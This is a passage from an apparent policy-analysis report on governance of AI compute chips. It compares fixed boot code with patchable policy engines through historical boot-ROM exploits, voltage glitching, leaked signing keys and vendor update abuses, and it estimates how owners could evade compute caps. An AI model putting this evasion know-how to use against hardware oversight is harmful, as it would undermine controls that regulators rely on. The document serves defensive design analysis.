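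Developers can often write a patch within a month. Ruohonen and Alami (2024), in *Fast Fixes and Faulty Drivers*, found that Linux developers took less than a month on average to repair regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. Getting a patch installed takes longer. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project beneath most server firmware, and reports that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines. Tacchella, Beozzo and colleagues (2026), in *Firmware Secure Updates Meet Formal Verification*, cite a survey of about a million internet-connected devices whose firmware was 19 months old on average. Expiring licences could speed up installation, but only by giving the authority the power to stop chips.

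Exposure also begins when an attacker finds the flaw, possibly long before the authority does. If owners kept each discovery secret for a year, the engine's expected exposure would be at least 18 months, twelve times that of the 2,000-line base. This is the best quantitative argument for small logic, but it depends on a delay that nobody can observe.

### Whether proof can remove the need for patches

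Dalrymple rejects the whole calculation. He argues that in software a sufficiently capable defender eventually beats any attacker, and he cites DARPA's HACMS programme as proof. He makes exceptions for physical and electromagnetic attacks and for supply-chain tampering.

HACMS teams rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small drone and an unmanned Boeing helicopter. They proved critical parts correct and confined older, unverified code to isolated compartments. Professional attackers who started inside one compartment of the helicopter's computer failed to reach the flight controls. This is good evidence that verification can stop skilled attackers for the length of a trial, but weaker evidence that no exploitable bugs remained, and the compartments still contained ordinary buggy software.

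The barrier between compartments was seL4, the verified operating-system core. When its developers completed the main proof in 2009, seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, with nearly half of that effort going into general tools that later projects could reuse. The developers found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 through testing and early use and 144 through verification.

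If proof effort grew in proportion to code size, a 2,000-line base would take between two and a half and five person-years at seL4's rate, and a 60,000-line engine between 75 and 140. The engine's real figure would probably be higher, because the parts of a large program interact. So proof was practical for a small base well before AI could help, and the base is also where an error does permanent damage.

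The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and several hundred lines of hand-written machine instructions were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler for some processors. A proof for a governed chip would still assume correct hardware, and the chip's owner could attack that hardware with voltage disturbances that make a correct program skip a step.

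Proofs can also cover much narrower claims. Tacchella and colleagues have each firmware update carry formal proofs that the device, or a server it trusts, checks before installation. The proofs cover three kinds of property:

- The update keeps the security settings within their permitted values.
- The program's control flow, the map of which steps can follow which, is identical to that of a reference version.
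- The update leaves the old paths through the program unchanged but may add new ones.

They built a prototype and ran it on applications from OP-TEE, an operating system for the protected areas of processors. None of the three properties establishes whether a compute count is right, because an engine can have the same control flow whether it adds the right number or a wrong one. The third property would allow a repair, but on its own it would also allow a new path that reports the chip's location.

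Errors in the specification are the hardest to remove. In Petrie and Aarne's second counting problem, a chip performs operations while it is still sending a result. If the specification treated sending as instantaneous, an engineer could prove that the log was complete, but the chip would still undercount. A proof also would not stop a developer from splitting one model into eight smaller ones. Proof therefore reduces the number of patches to the engine but leaves the number of rule changes about the same.

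### What AI does to the patch count

With AI, people now find old flaws much faster. In early 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found a bug in 1998 code in OpenBSD, the system that Ozment and Schechter studied. Niels Provos, who wrote the code as a doctoral student, confirmed that the mistake was his, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*. The search took two days and about $20,000 of computing, and also found several dozen other problems. PC Gamer's *Anthropic's new Claude Mythos AI model has apparently found thousands of vulnerabilities* quotes the company as saying that the successful run cost under $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

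Anthropic sells the model, so outside accounts carry more weight. In October the maintainer of radare2, a tool for taking programs apart, submitted his project to Anthropic's free scanner. He had already fixed everything that an OpenAI system had found earlier in the year. In *Myths in R2Land*, he reports that the scanner found 372 further flaws in just over a million lines, with instructions for reproducing each one, and that he spotted no false positives (pancake, 2026). That is about 0.37 flaws per thousand lines, fifteen times the density assumed above. Many of the 372 are probably not exploitable, and one person maintains radare2 as a hobby, so the figure does not apply directly to audited boot code. But it suggests that the assumed density is not pessimistic, and it shows that one clean-up with AI can leave many flaws for the next model to find.

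For logic already on chips, this pushes the patch count up. Pancake notes that version 150 of Firefox shipped with 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos had found. The work took Mozilla about two months and more than 100 developers. Shi and colleagues counted about 180 Firefox flaws a year, but they used public databases, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. When Anthropic announced Mythos, 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Repair and review had become the slowest steps, and a scheme that needed five governments to read every patch would slow the process further.

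For logic that hasn't been manufactured yet, the effect is the opposite. Designers can pay for the same search before they fix the mask ROM, and $20,000 is trivial compared with the cost of designing a chip. But a better model may appear after the chips ship. If it found every flaw on the first day, a flaw in the base would stay open for all 60 months. The 2,000-line base would then do worse than any engine the authority could patch within two months, up from one month.

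AI also shortens the time that an authority has to respond. Anthropic reported that Mythos took hours to write working exploits that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. Owners with such a model could turn a published patch into an exploit almost at once and use it for nearly all of a three-month firmware lifetime. Shorter lifetimes would leave them less time to use the exploit, but the authority would have to sign firmware more often.

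The evidence on proofs is much thinner. Dalrymple gave no figures for his forecast that AI will reduce the effort of verification, though he thought it could perhaps do some of the work already. If AI cut the effort per line to a tenth of what seL4 took, verifying the 60,000-line engine would take 8 to 14 person-years, which a chip company or a government could easily afford. People would still have to read the specification and check that it matched what the parties had agreed. Reducing the effort of proof would also speed up repairs, because each change to a verified engine breaks part of its proof, and engineers have to redo that part before the chip will accept the patch.

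## What happened when unchangeable boot code had bugs

The break-even times above assume that a flaw in the fixed base stays open until the owner scraps the chip. Phones, games consoles and PC chipsets have all shipped with faulty mask ROM, and their history largely supports this assumption. In the cases below, no maker repaired the ROM of a chip it had already sold, but in some cases later software blocked access to the flaw or a separate part of the chip limited the damage.

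### Flaws that only new chips cured

In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for SecureROM, the mask ROM in Apple's mobile chips. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up. It affected seven generations of chip, from A5 to A11, which were used in the iPhone 4S through the iPhone X and in some iPads, watches and Apple TVs. That December, Hatleback, Dormann and Manion wrote for the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies and researchers handle security flaws, that they knew of no practical solution except to replace the device.

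To use the exploit, an attacker had to connect the phone to a computer while the phone was starting and put it into a mode meant for reloading firmware. The exploit's effects disappeared at the next restart. The attacker also could not read data protected by the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, without the user's PIN or fingerprint.

The first two limits would do little to help a regulator. The owner of a governed chip already has physical access and can repeat an exploit at every restart, and a data-centre chip may run for months between restarts. The advisory's severity score of 5.6 out of 10 takes into account the need for local access, which would not slow such an owner. The Secure Enclave is a more useful precedent. If a governed chip kept its private key in a second processor with its own boot code, an owner who took over the first processor could not copy the key, though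 the second might still sign whatever the first sent it.

NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch, had a bug in its boot ROM. Temkin (2018), in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, reported that the ROM's USB recovery code sometimes copied as much data as the connected computer requested, without checking how much the code was supposed to send. According to NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, the entry in the American government's vulnerability database, the bug affects some Tegra processors released before 2016, and an attacker needs physical access to the USB connection.

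Recovery mode accepts only signed commands, but the chip made the faulty copy before it checked the signature. The attacker's code also ran before the chip blocked access to the keys stored in its fuses, so the attacker could read them. The equivalent on a flexHEG device would be the private key used to sign claims about the chip's use. An owner who extracted it could sign false claims on an ordinary computer, and restarting the chip would not make the key secret again.

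Temkin had no remedy for people who already owned a device. Cisco, which used the same processor in some of its products, released a partial fix, an update that permanently disables recovery mode (Cisco, 2018). The ROM still has the bug, but an attacker can no longer reach it through recovery mode. Cisco could expect its customers to install the update because they wanted secure equipment, but someone who had bought a Switch to run their own software on it would have had good reason to refuse such an update.

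Intel's flaw, CVE-2019-0090, affected the Converged Security and Management Engine, a small security processor in many Intel chipsets that has its own mask ROM and checks the firmware of other components. A circuit controls which of those components can write to the engine's memory. Intel (2020) explained in a white paper that this protection was off by default after a reset and stayed off for several hundred microseconds until the ROM turned it on. A component that wrote to the memory during that gap could interfere with the ROM program as it ran.

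A flaw in unchangeable boot code affected most Intel chipsets of the previous five years, according to SecurityWeek. To exploit it, an attacker needed control of a suitable component, such as the one that handles a laptop's motion sensors, or a computer whose maker had skipped the final locking step of production. Positive Technologies, the security firm that demonstrated an attack, recommended in *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* that users consider moving to tenth-generation or later Intel processors.

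On some servers, the engine also runs Node Manager, which enforces power limits and reports measurements. According to Intel, an attacker who exploited the flaw could make the server ignore the administrator's power limits, and nobody could then trust its measurements. A compute cap that relied on a similar processor could fail in the same way, with the chip still reporting that it was under the cap.

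Intel could mitigate the flaw with firmware. On one chipset family, an update blocked the dangerous writes before the engine reset. On two others, an update for a related flaw turned off a USB debugging connection. These measures depend on rollback protection. Only four of the eight chipset families Intel listed had it in hardware, and on three of those, the computer's maker had to enable it during production. The permanent fix was to make new chips with the memory protection on from the start.

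Firmware updates also could not restore trust in a key that had already leaked. After a compromise, Intel's chips can obtain a new attestation key from an Intel server. The key that secures this process is derived from the chipset key, a master secret set in fuses at the factory, which the ROM flaw could also expose. An attacker who had copied the chipset key could probably obtain the replacement key as well.

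### Three more in 2026

In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an exploit for the next two generations of Apple chips, A12 and A13. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) reports that the researchers traced the flaw to the USB controller hardware, which could write data outside its allotted memory, rather than to Apple's software. The A11 is not vulnerable to this exploit because its USB software resets the controller's position in memory after every packet. The A14 and later chips are protected because their boot code sets up a memory protection feature correctly. On the A13, a newer defence against memory tampering made the attack much harder but did not stop it.

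The Usbliter8 attack needs a USB connection to the phone. It does not directly compromise the Secure Enclave, but the researchers think it makes attacks on the enclave easier, according to SecurityWeek's *New Exploit Bypasses Apple’s Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones*. Apple confirmed that newer chips are safe and that the exploit gives no direct access to user data, according to TechNadu's *Usbliter8 Exploit Targets Apple SecureROM in Older iPhones, iPhone XS–11*.

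A month earlier, Qualcomm had confirmed a flaw that researchers at the security company Kaspersky had found in the ROM of several of its chips. *Vulnerabilità BootROM nei chip Qualcomm*, a news report by the Italian site Punto Informatico, places the flaw in the protocol for emergency download mode, which repairers use over USB to revive a phone that won't start. The affected chips include a modem used in industrial equipment and processors from cheap smartphones. Qualcomm cannot patch the chips it has already sold, but it promised to fix the problem in future ones.

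The third case, Microsoft's Xbox One, is the best evidence for small fixed code. Markus Gaasedelen presented the first successful attack on the console's boot ROM in 2026, about twelve years after its release. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes the ROM as heavily reviewed, with about 19 kilobytes of executable code. Assuming roughly ten bytes of machine code per line of C, that is around 2,000 lines, the size assumed above for a small fixed base. Console owners had a strong motive to break the ROM because it stopped them from running pirated games and their own software.

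Gaasedelen hacked the Xbox One without relying on a programming mistake. He briefly disturbed the chip's supply voltage at two moments during start-up, which made the processor skip or corrupt steps of a program that was otherwise working as intended. After a long search for the right timing, the attack succeeded about once in 10,000 attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, reports Gaasedelen's view that no patch can fix it, and notes that the attack gives control of every layer of software, including the security processor.

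The odds matter more for a data centre than for one console. Suppose a governed chip had the same weakness and took ten seconds to restart. An attacker would need about 28 hours to get into one chip. With 100 sets of equipment, getting into 10,000 chips once each would take almost four months. An owner might accept that for chips that then ran for a year, but a design that forced a restart, and so a new attack, every week would make the attack useless at that scale. Petrie's redundant blocks would make the attack much harder still.

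### When makers left a way to correct the ROM

Some makers have tried to avoid permanent flaws by adding a way to correct the ROM. NVIDIA gave the Tegra X1 fuses that could hold small corrections. These did not help existing owners because, according to Temkin, burning the fuse that marks a unit as a finished product also blocks access to the corrections. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) likewise reports that the ROM accepts minor patches only in the factory. Temkin recommended that new units leave the factory with a correction that limits the size of the faulty replies.

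Locking the fuses before sale prevented anyone from using them to attack a finished device, but it also prevented NVIDIA from using them to repair one. The LPC55S69, a small security chip from the Dutch company NXP, shows the opposite risk. Oxide, a server maker, was considering using the chip to check that the firmware in its servers could be trusted. NXP did not publish the ROM code, so Oxide's engineers reverse-engineered it and found an undocumented circuit.

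A circuit in NXP's LPC55S69 chip could replace a few dozen bytes of the ROM's contents as the processor read them, which let NXP correct bugs after manufacturing the chip. *Exploiting Undocumented Hardware Blocks in the LPC55S69* (Abbott, 2021) reported that unprivileged software could also use the circuit to change functions that trusted programs relied on. Abbott showed that replacing a few dozen bytes was enough to make the signature check approve any firmware.

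The changes disappeared whenever the chip reset, so they did not undermine the signature check at start-up, but a program already running could still use them to gain higher privileges. Customers could configure the chip's memory protection to block access to the circuit, but only if they knew the circuit existed. Abbott's preferred remedy was a lock blocking further changes until the next reset, which NXP's hardware did not have. MITRE's *CVE-2021-31532* (2021), the official record of the flaw, lists the same circuit in several other NXP product lines.

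Abbott's demonstration also suggests that an authority with the power to correct a governance base could be dangerous even if it could change only a few dozen bytes. Those bytes could turn off the signature check, and with it every limit in the base. The authority would also have to prove that it was entitled to make each correction, and makers have got that check wrong too, as AMD did with the signatures on its processors' microcode.

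A correction circuit that nobody can use after sale avoids this danger. It can fix flaws found between the design of the mask ROM and the delivery of the chip, when AI tools might well find some, but it can't fix flaws found later.

Oxide found a second problem in December 2021 while studying how the chip handles updates. NXP had put code in the ROM to read signed update files, so that a customer could recover a chip whose main firmware no longer worked. *Another vulnerability in the LPC55S69 ROM* (Abbott, 2022) explains that this code copied the start of the file into memory before checking the signature, and that an unchecked number in the file set how much it copied. An attacker could therefore exploit it with an unsigned update. The attacker could also read the secret from which the chip derives its identity.

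NXP told Oxide that only a new revision of the ROM would correct the flaw. NXP's *MCU ROM SB2 loader Vulnerability* (2022) notes that normal start-up does not use the faulty code, so customers could protect existing chips by turning off the update and recovery modes, if their products could work without them. The bulletin gives manufacturing dates from mid-2022 for most corrected parts, about five months after NXP received the report. It lists no corrected version for three of the affected product lines.

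Before this second discovery, NXP had told Oxide that it showed its ROM code only to approved, certified testing laboratories. The episode shows that a certified review can miss a fairly ordinary flaw, though it does not prove that publishing the code would have exposed this one. Governments that distrusted each other would have even less reason to accept a fixed base that only the manufacturer's chosen reviewers had seen.

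### Where the bugs were

Several of these flaws were in recovery or update code, which makers include so that somebody can revive a broken device. The table sorts the eight flaws by whether a fixed base without such code would have avoided them. The last column shows whether a mathematical proof that the ROM program handles memory correctly would probably have caught them.

| Flaw | What went wrong | In code for recovery or updates? | Would a proof have caught it? |
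|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A5 to A11 | Use of memory already given up | Yes | Probably |
| Tegra X1 | Unchecked copy length | Yes | Probably |
| Intel, CVE-2019-0090 | Memory protection off at reset | No | No, unless it modelled the reset |
| NXP correction circuit | Open to unprivileged software | No | No |
| NXP update reader | Unchecked copy length | Yes | Probably |
| Qualcomm | Memory corruption in emergency download | Yes | Probably |
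| Apple A12 and A13 | Faulty USB circuit and weak memory settings | Yes, in the USB connection used for it | Not if it assumed a correct circuit |
| Xbox One | Voltage disturbance during start-up | No | No |

Five of the eight known flaws involve recovery or update routes, so removing those routes would have removed those five flaws. Researchers probably found so many there partly because recovery modes are a natural place to start looking, since they accept data from a cable before most of the chip's other defences are running. If makers removed recovery modes, attackers would spend more time on the remaining inputs.

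Even a fixed base has to read licences and the first piece of replaceable firmware, and the owner can tamper with both. One of Gaasedelen's two disturbances came while the Xbox ROM was copying the header of its next program from rewritable memory. But a designer can make these inputs much simpler than USB. If every licence has the same length, the base never has to trust a number in the message to decide how much to copy, which would rule out the mistake that NVIDIA and NXP both made. Petrie's licence check could work this way, because its random numbers and signatures have fixed sizes.

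Removing recovery altogether would be expensive for owners. As Abbott points out, a bug during an update can leave a device that doesn't work, which is why makers provide a mode that does not depend on the installed firmware. An AI chip costs far more than a microcontroller, and a data centre would not want to throw one away after a power cut during an update. A compromise would be a recovery route in which the base only copies a fixed amount of data into rewritable storage, without interpreting it, and then restarts the chip so that the usual signature check applies.

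The table also shows a limit to Dalrymple's claim that verification can remove exploitable bugs. A proof would probably have caught four of these flaws, all of them errors in handling memory. The others came from circuits, settings or physical attack. Even a correct proof about the A12's boot code could have left the phone open to attack, because the USB circuit did not behave as its specification required. The A11 had the same kind of fault and was protected only by an extra precaution in its software.

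Small code can lack precautions like that one. Temkin found that the Tegra ROM omitted common defences against memory errors, apparently to keep it simple and save space. The Xbox ROM was also small but had several defences, including memory isolation and random delays to frustrate timing attacks. One success cannot show that those defences explain the twelve years, but it suggests that designers should not judge code by its line count alone.

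The eight cases do not show how often boot ROMs fail, because researchers publish when they break a ROM and rarely when they try and fail. Popular phones and consoles also attract more attention than most chips. The published cases leave out flaws that attackers keep secret. Temkin warned that other groups seemed to have the same or an equivalent exploit, and that one of them planned to sell it. According to SecurityWeek, Intel first learned of its flaw from a partner, and Positive Technologies found it independently later.

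### What to leave out of the ROM

Abbott notes that makers may have to finish the ROM well before other code, and that several of NXP's corrections concerned power settings that engineers may not settle until late in development. Code for such settings does not need to be permanent, because the maker can put it in the second stage of the boot chain, which signed updates can change.

Two open-source designs for security processors divide the work this way. In OpenTitan, which Google started with several partners, the ROM checks the signature on a second stage called the ROM extension, which continues the start-up process. In Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA began for data-centre chips, the ROM derives keys that identify the device and checks the signature on the "first mutable code". Both projects publish their ROM code, so outsiders can look for flaws before a maker commits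 it to silicon. Both are too new to have a history in the field like the Xbox One's.

A governance base could follow the same rule and keep only the signature check, the public keys, the version fuses and perhaps a licence counter. The update authority could then change everything in the second stage. That matters little for power settings, but the authority could also remove any limit on itself that the second stage was supposed to enforce. The history of boot ROMs therefore supports a fixed base that checks who signed an update, but gives much less support to a larger one that judges what the update does.

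### How long a permanent flaw would matter

Phones stay in use for a long time. TechSpot notes that Apple's iOS 27 still supports the iPhone 11, whose A13 chip dates from 2019, so a flaw made public in 2026 affects phones that Apple still maintains. AI chips lose their importance sooner. If each generation's successor arrives two years after launch, the estimate that Petrie and Aarne cite implies that a generation matters at the frontier for about 4.7 to 5.9 years, including 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears.

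Applying that lifetime to the ROM flaws gives a rough idea of how much they would have mattered on AI chips.

| Chip | Released | Flaw made public | Frontier use left at that point, for an AI chip of the same age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A11 | 2017 | 2019 | About 2.7 to 3.9 years |
| Tegra X1 | 2015 | 2018 | About 1.7 to 2.9 years |
| Apple A12 | 2018 | 2026 | None |
| Xbox One processor | 2013 | 2026 | None |

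On this measure, a ROM as strong as the Xbox One's would have held for several years beyond the period when it mattered most. The comparison makes fixed logic look better than it should, for two reasons. First, the dates are those of public disclosure, and a state trying to escape a compute cap could put far more effort into an AI chip than hobbyists put into a console, and would not publish what it found. Second, older chips remain useful for running finished models and training smaller ones, and some rules might cover those uses.

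Reusing the same fixed base across chip generations prolongs the exposure. Apple shipped the checkm8 flaw in six more generations after the chip that introduced it. Suppose a maker of AI chips launches a generation every two years with the same fixed base, and somebody publishes a flaw one year after a launch. If the next generation is too far along to change, the first corrected chips would arrive three years after the disclosure. The flawed chips would stay useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, until 5.7 to 6.9 years after the disclosure. The maker could shorten this by revising the ROM partway through a generation, as NXP did with its microcontrollers.

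A maker could write a new base for each generation, so that one flaw would not affect them all. But a new base would not have survived years of attacks as the old one had, and reviewers from every government involved would have to examine it from the beginning.

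## What holders of update authority have done with it

The danger of a patchable engine depends on whether the people who sign its patches use that power for more than repairs. Nobody has yet held that power over governance logic, but makers of consoles, printers, graphics cards and processors have signed updates for their own products for decades. Some of those updates did things buyers had not agreed to.

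### New rules presented as security fixes

On 1 April 2010 Sony released version 3.21 of the PlayStation 3's system software, which removed a feature called Install Other OS. Owners of older models had used it to run Linux on their consoles. Sony's announcement, *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010), gave "security concerns" as the reason and did not explain them.

Sony's security concerns were probably real. In January the hacker George Hotz had announced that he used Linux on a PlayStation 3 to get past the software that restricted Linux's access to the rest of the console. His method relied partly on electrical interference with the memory, which is hard to fix in software. Sony closed the hole by removing Linux for everyone, including owners who had never tried to get past the console's security. The update was therefore both a patch and a rule change, and a reviewer who asked only whether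 it fixed a real security problem would have approved it.

PlayStation 3 owners could refuse firmware 3.21, but they then lost access to Sony's online network, to any game or Blu-ray disc that needed version 3.21 or later, and to all later improvements. If they accepted it, they lost whatever they had stored under Linux unless they copied it first. Sony's follow-up notice, *PS3 Firmware 3.21 Coming April 1st* (2010), said that nothing would change for most owners. Commenters under the first announcement passed on a report that Amazon had refunded a European buyer £84 because consumer law there requires goods to match their description. American owners sued, and after several years Sony agreed to pay $3.75 million to settle. An operating licence that required the latest firmware would force the same choice on the owner of a governed chip, except that an owner who refused would lose the use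 of the whole chip.

HP used a printer update to favor its own cartridges. On 13 September 2016, several models in its OfficeJet range stopped accepting cartridges that did not contain an HP security chip. HP had delivered the code months earlier with a start date built in, so an owner who tested the printer after installing the update would have found nothing wrong. The people who approve a governed chip's firmware would likewise have to read the code, because testing could miss a change set to take effect later.

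HP apologised that month for communicating badly and offered an optional update that removed the check from the affected printers, but it kept the practice on other models. In 2018 it settled an American class action for $1.5 million, and in 2020 Italy's competition authority fined it €10 million, partly for not telling buyers clearly about the restriction. HP has defended the practice on security grounds, and a researcher in its bug-bounty programme showed that a cartridge's chip could be used to attack a printer, but HP could have fixed that flaw without blocking every rival's chip. In a 2025 American settlement, HP paid customers no damages but agreed to let owners of some models decline the updates.

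In both cases a single company held the key, had money at stake and did not need anyone else's approval. If HP had needed a signature from even one rival cartridge maker, it could not have shipped the block. This supports k-of-n approval, provided the approvers' interests differ.

### A signed mistake on a graphics card

The case closest to a governance rule on an AI chip is the limit NVIDIA put on its GeForce RTX 3060 graphics card. The card went on sale in February 2021, when people were buying graphics cards in bulk to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. NVIDIA combined changes to the card's hardware, firmware and driver (the software that lets a computer use the card) to halve its Ethereum mining speed. Like a policy engine, the limiter had to distinguish restricted work from permitted work, because games were supposed to run at full speed.

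According to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, NVIDIA told PC Gamer that a "secure handshake" between driver, chip and firmware prevented users from removing the card's limit on Ethereum mining. Within three weeks NVIDIA had removed it by accident. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reports that driver 470.05, a test version for developers and members of Microsoft's Windows preview programme, lacked the complete throttling code for Ethereum. Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, notes that the first reports from Japan described a special firmware image as well as the driver, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* says that installing the driver was enough.

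An NVIDIA spokesman told TechRadar that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and that the company had withdrawn it (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*). But miners could keep using copies already in circulation. That May, NVIDIA began shipping revised cards that needed a newer driver, though cards already sold would still work with the faulty driver.

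The handshake could not help, because the driver did come from NVIDIA. Rollback protection would not have helped at first either, since the faulty version was the newest. A regulator in NVIDIA's position would have had to sign a corrected version and then use expiring licences to make owners install it, because otherwise any owner who wanted to escape the rule could have kept the faulty one.

A common precaution is to sign development software with a separate key that chips on sale do not trust, but this can fail too. Matrosov and Pagani (2025) report in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* that their firmware-security company, Binarly, found PCs on sale that trusted a test key labelled "DO NOT TRUST". About 10% of the firmware images they checked had a problem of this kind, and the secret half of one such key had been public since a leak in 2023.

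### A court order for a signature

Other people can also try to use a holder's update authority for their own purposes. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone 5C used by one of the two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino the previous December. The attacker's employer, San Bernardino County, owned the phone and had consented to the search. The FBI could not try every passcode, because the phone added delays after wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten. The order called for Apple to supply software that removed these obstacles. The phone would run the software without the passcode, but only if Apple had signed it.

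The order allowed Apple to tie the software to that one phone's identity number, so that it would not work on any other. Apple did not deny that it could write the software, and estimated that this would take six to ten people two to four weeks. It objected that governments would then ask for the same thing repeatedly, and that the All Writs Act of 1789, which the judge relied on, did not let a court compel a company to write code. On 29 February a magistrate judge in New York agreed with Apple about the Act in a case involving another iPhone.

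The day before the California hearing, the government said that an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. On 28 March, 41 days after the order, the government reported that it had the phone's data and withdrew its request, so no court settled the matter and Apple never signed the software.

The Apple case shows that a government can try to direct an update authority within its jurisdiction, although Apple did not abuse its authority. Google later cited this kind of pressure as a reason for requiring the user's password before its Pixel security chip accepts new firmware. Requiring signatures from several countries would protect a governed chip in a different way, because no single court could compel all the signers. A chip that needed only its manufacturer's signature would have neither protection, and the public might never learn of a secret order.

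### When other people can sign

A flaw in a signing system can also give outsiders the update authority's power. In September 2024 researchers at Google told AMD that they could forge updates to the microcode of its Zen processors. Microcode is the lowest layer of a processor's programming and determines what each instruction does. AMD said the flaw, CVE-2024-56161, was in the loader that checks signatures on these updates. It warned that an attacker with administrator access could install malicious microcode and defeat the protections for a customer's data on a shared server.

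*Re* (Solar Designer, 2025), a message to a security mailing list, quotes Google's explanation that AMD had computed the fingerprint of each update with a function that is safe for that purpose only if its key is secret. Every chip of a given type needed the same key, so extracting it from one would have exposed them all. Nobody needed to extract it, because AMD had used an example key printed in a public American standard, from the first Zen generation until at least the fourth.

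AMD fixed the flaw with an update, although the loader was in ROM. Microcode updates override code in ROM, and AMD also updated a separate security processor so that it installs the new checking routine before the main processor can load anything forged. The makers of the phones and consoles with faulty boot ROMs had no such override. AMD could therefore patch a hole in the signature check itself, which would not have been possible with small fixed logic.

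The repair took time and depended on many companies. AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December 2024, 83 days after Google's report. When Google announced the flaw on 3 February 2025, AMD didn't expect a fix for its newest server chips until April. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* (2025), the complete fix has to come through the computer maker's BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, not an operating-system update. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected.

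For a regulator, the attacker with administrator access would be the chip's owner, who could decline to install the BIOS update. AMD's fix partly addresses this, because a customer renting part of a server can request a signed report that shows whether the machine has the update. An inspector could refuse proofs from any chip whose report came from an older version. That is close to the flexHEG designers' preference for verification without forced updates.

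The episode also shows how secrecy keeps outsiders from reviewing a patch. In January 2025 the computer maker ASUS published a trial version of the fix ahead of schedule. Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers whom AMD credits with finding the flaw, wrote on the mailing list that this was the first time he had been allowed to see the patch. AMD had a good reason to limit access while most machines were exposed, but one of the people best placed to check the fix could not see it until more than a month after customers got it.

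Attackers can also steal a signing key. In April 2023, attackers broke into the Taiwanese computer maker MSI and, when it refused to pay a ransom, published what they had stolen, according to iTnews' *MSI Boot Guard keys leaked*. The files included keys for signing the firmware of 57 products and keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks the first firmware that a PC runs. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) reports that the Boot Guard leak affected 166 products, whereas Matrosov and Pagani give 116.

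Clevo, another Taiwanese manufacturer, published its own Boot Guard keys by including them in a firmware update package. Matrosov and Pagani found the leaked keys in use in 15 firmware images for computers sold by Gigabyte. CERT/CC's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (October 2025) reported that Clevo had removed the package but had not announced a remedy for the affected computers.

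A new key would not help those computers, because a PC with Boot Guard stores a fingerprint of its maker's public key in fuses. Matrosov and Pagani explain that this is why machines are still vulnerable years after a leak. The test keys labelled "DO NOT TRUST" were in rewritable storage, so makers could replace them. After Binarly disclosed the use of these test keys in July 2024, the share of affected firmware dropped sharply, and by May 2025 Binarly had not found them on any device released that year.

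This is good evidence for letting signed updates replace the public key on a governed chip, even though doing so gives the update authority more power. It also supports Petrie's proposal to use a different key for each batch of chips, although the company would then have more keys to protect. Matrosov and Pagani counted 154 different master keys in Lenovo's firmware over four years and only six in Acer's. When a company uses more keys, a leaked key exposes fewer machines.

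These accounts identify no victims of the MSI or Clevo leaks. Binarly compared MSI's published firmware with earlier releases and concluded that nobody had planted malicious code in it. That check could not rule out an attacker who privately signed firmware for one target. On a governed chip, the attacker might well be the owner, who would have no reason to report it.

### What a waiting period cost Compound

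Requiring a delay before every update can make misuse harder, but it also delays repairs. Compound is a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain. Holders of its token, COMP, vote on changes to its code, and no company can override them. OpenZeppelin's *Compound TUSD Integration Issue Retrospective* describes a two-day wait before voting starts, three days of voting, and another two-day wait before an approved change takes effect. The final wait gives investors who dislike the change time to withdraw their money.

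In September 2021 Compound's voters approved Proposal 62 by 729,781 votes to none. The proposal changed how Compound handed out COMP as a reward to its users, and it contained a bug that let some users claim far more than they were due. The bug had got through both the review period and the vote.

| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 September | Proposal 62 takes effect, and some users start claiming too much COMP |
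| Within hours | A member submits Proposal 63, which would switch off all rewards for the time being |
| 3 October | Another 202,472 COMP, worth about $68 million, moves into the faulty program |
| 6 October | The member cancels Proposal 63, because it would have broken other services that rely on claiming COMP |
| 8 October | Proposal 64 repairs the bug, nine days after it appeared |

Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* puts the repair a day later, on the Saturday.

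Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said there were "no admin controls or community tools" to stop the payments and put the worst possible loss at 280,000 COMP, about $80 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. His estimate was too low because the faulty program could receive more tokens from Compound's reserve. After the transfer of 3 October, four users drained $21.5 million, Forkast reported.

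Compound (2021) gave the final count two weeks after the bug appeared. Users had returned 163,000 COMP, about 200,000 were still missing, and another 130,000 had stayed in the program unclaimed. At about $300 each, the missing tokens were worth roughly $60 million.

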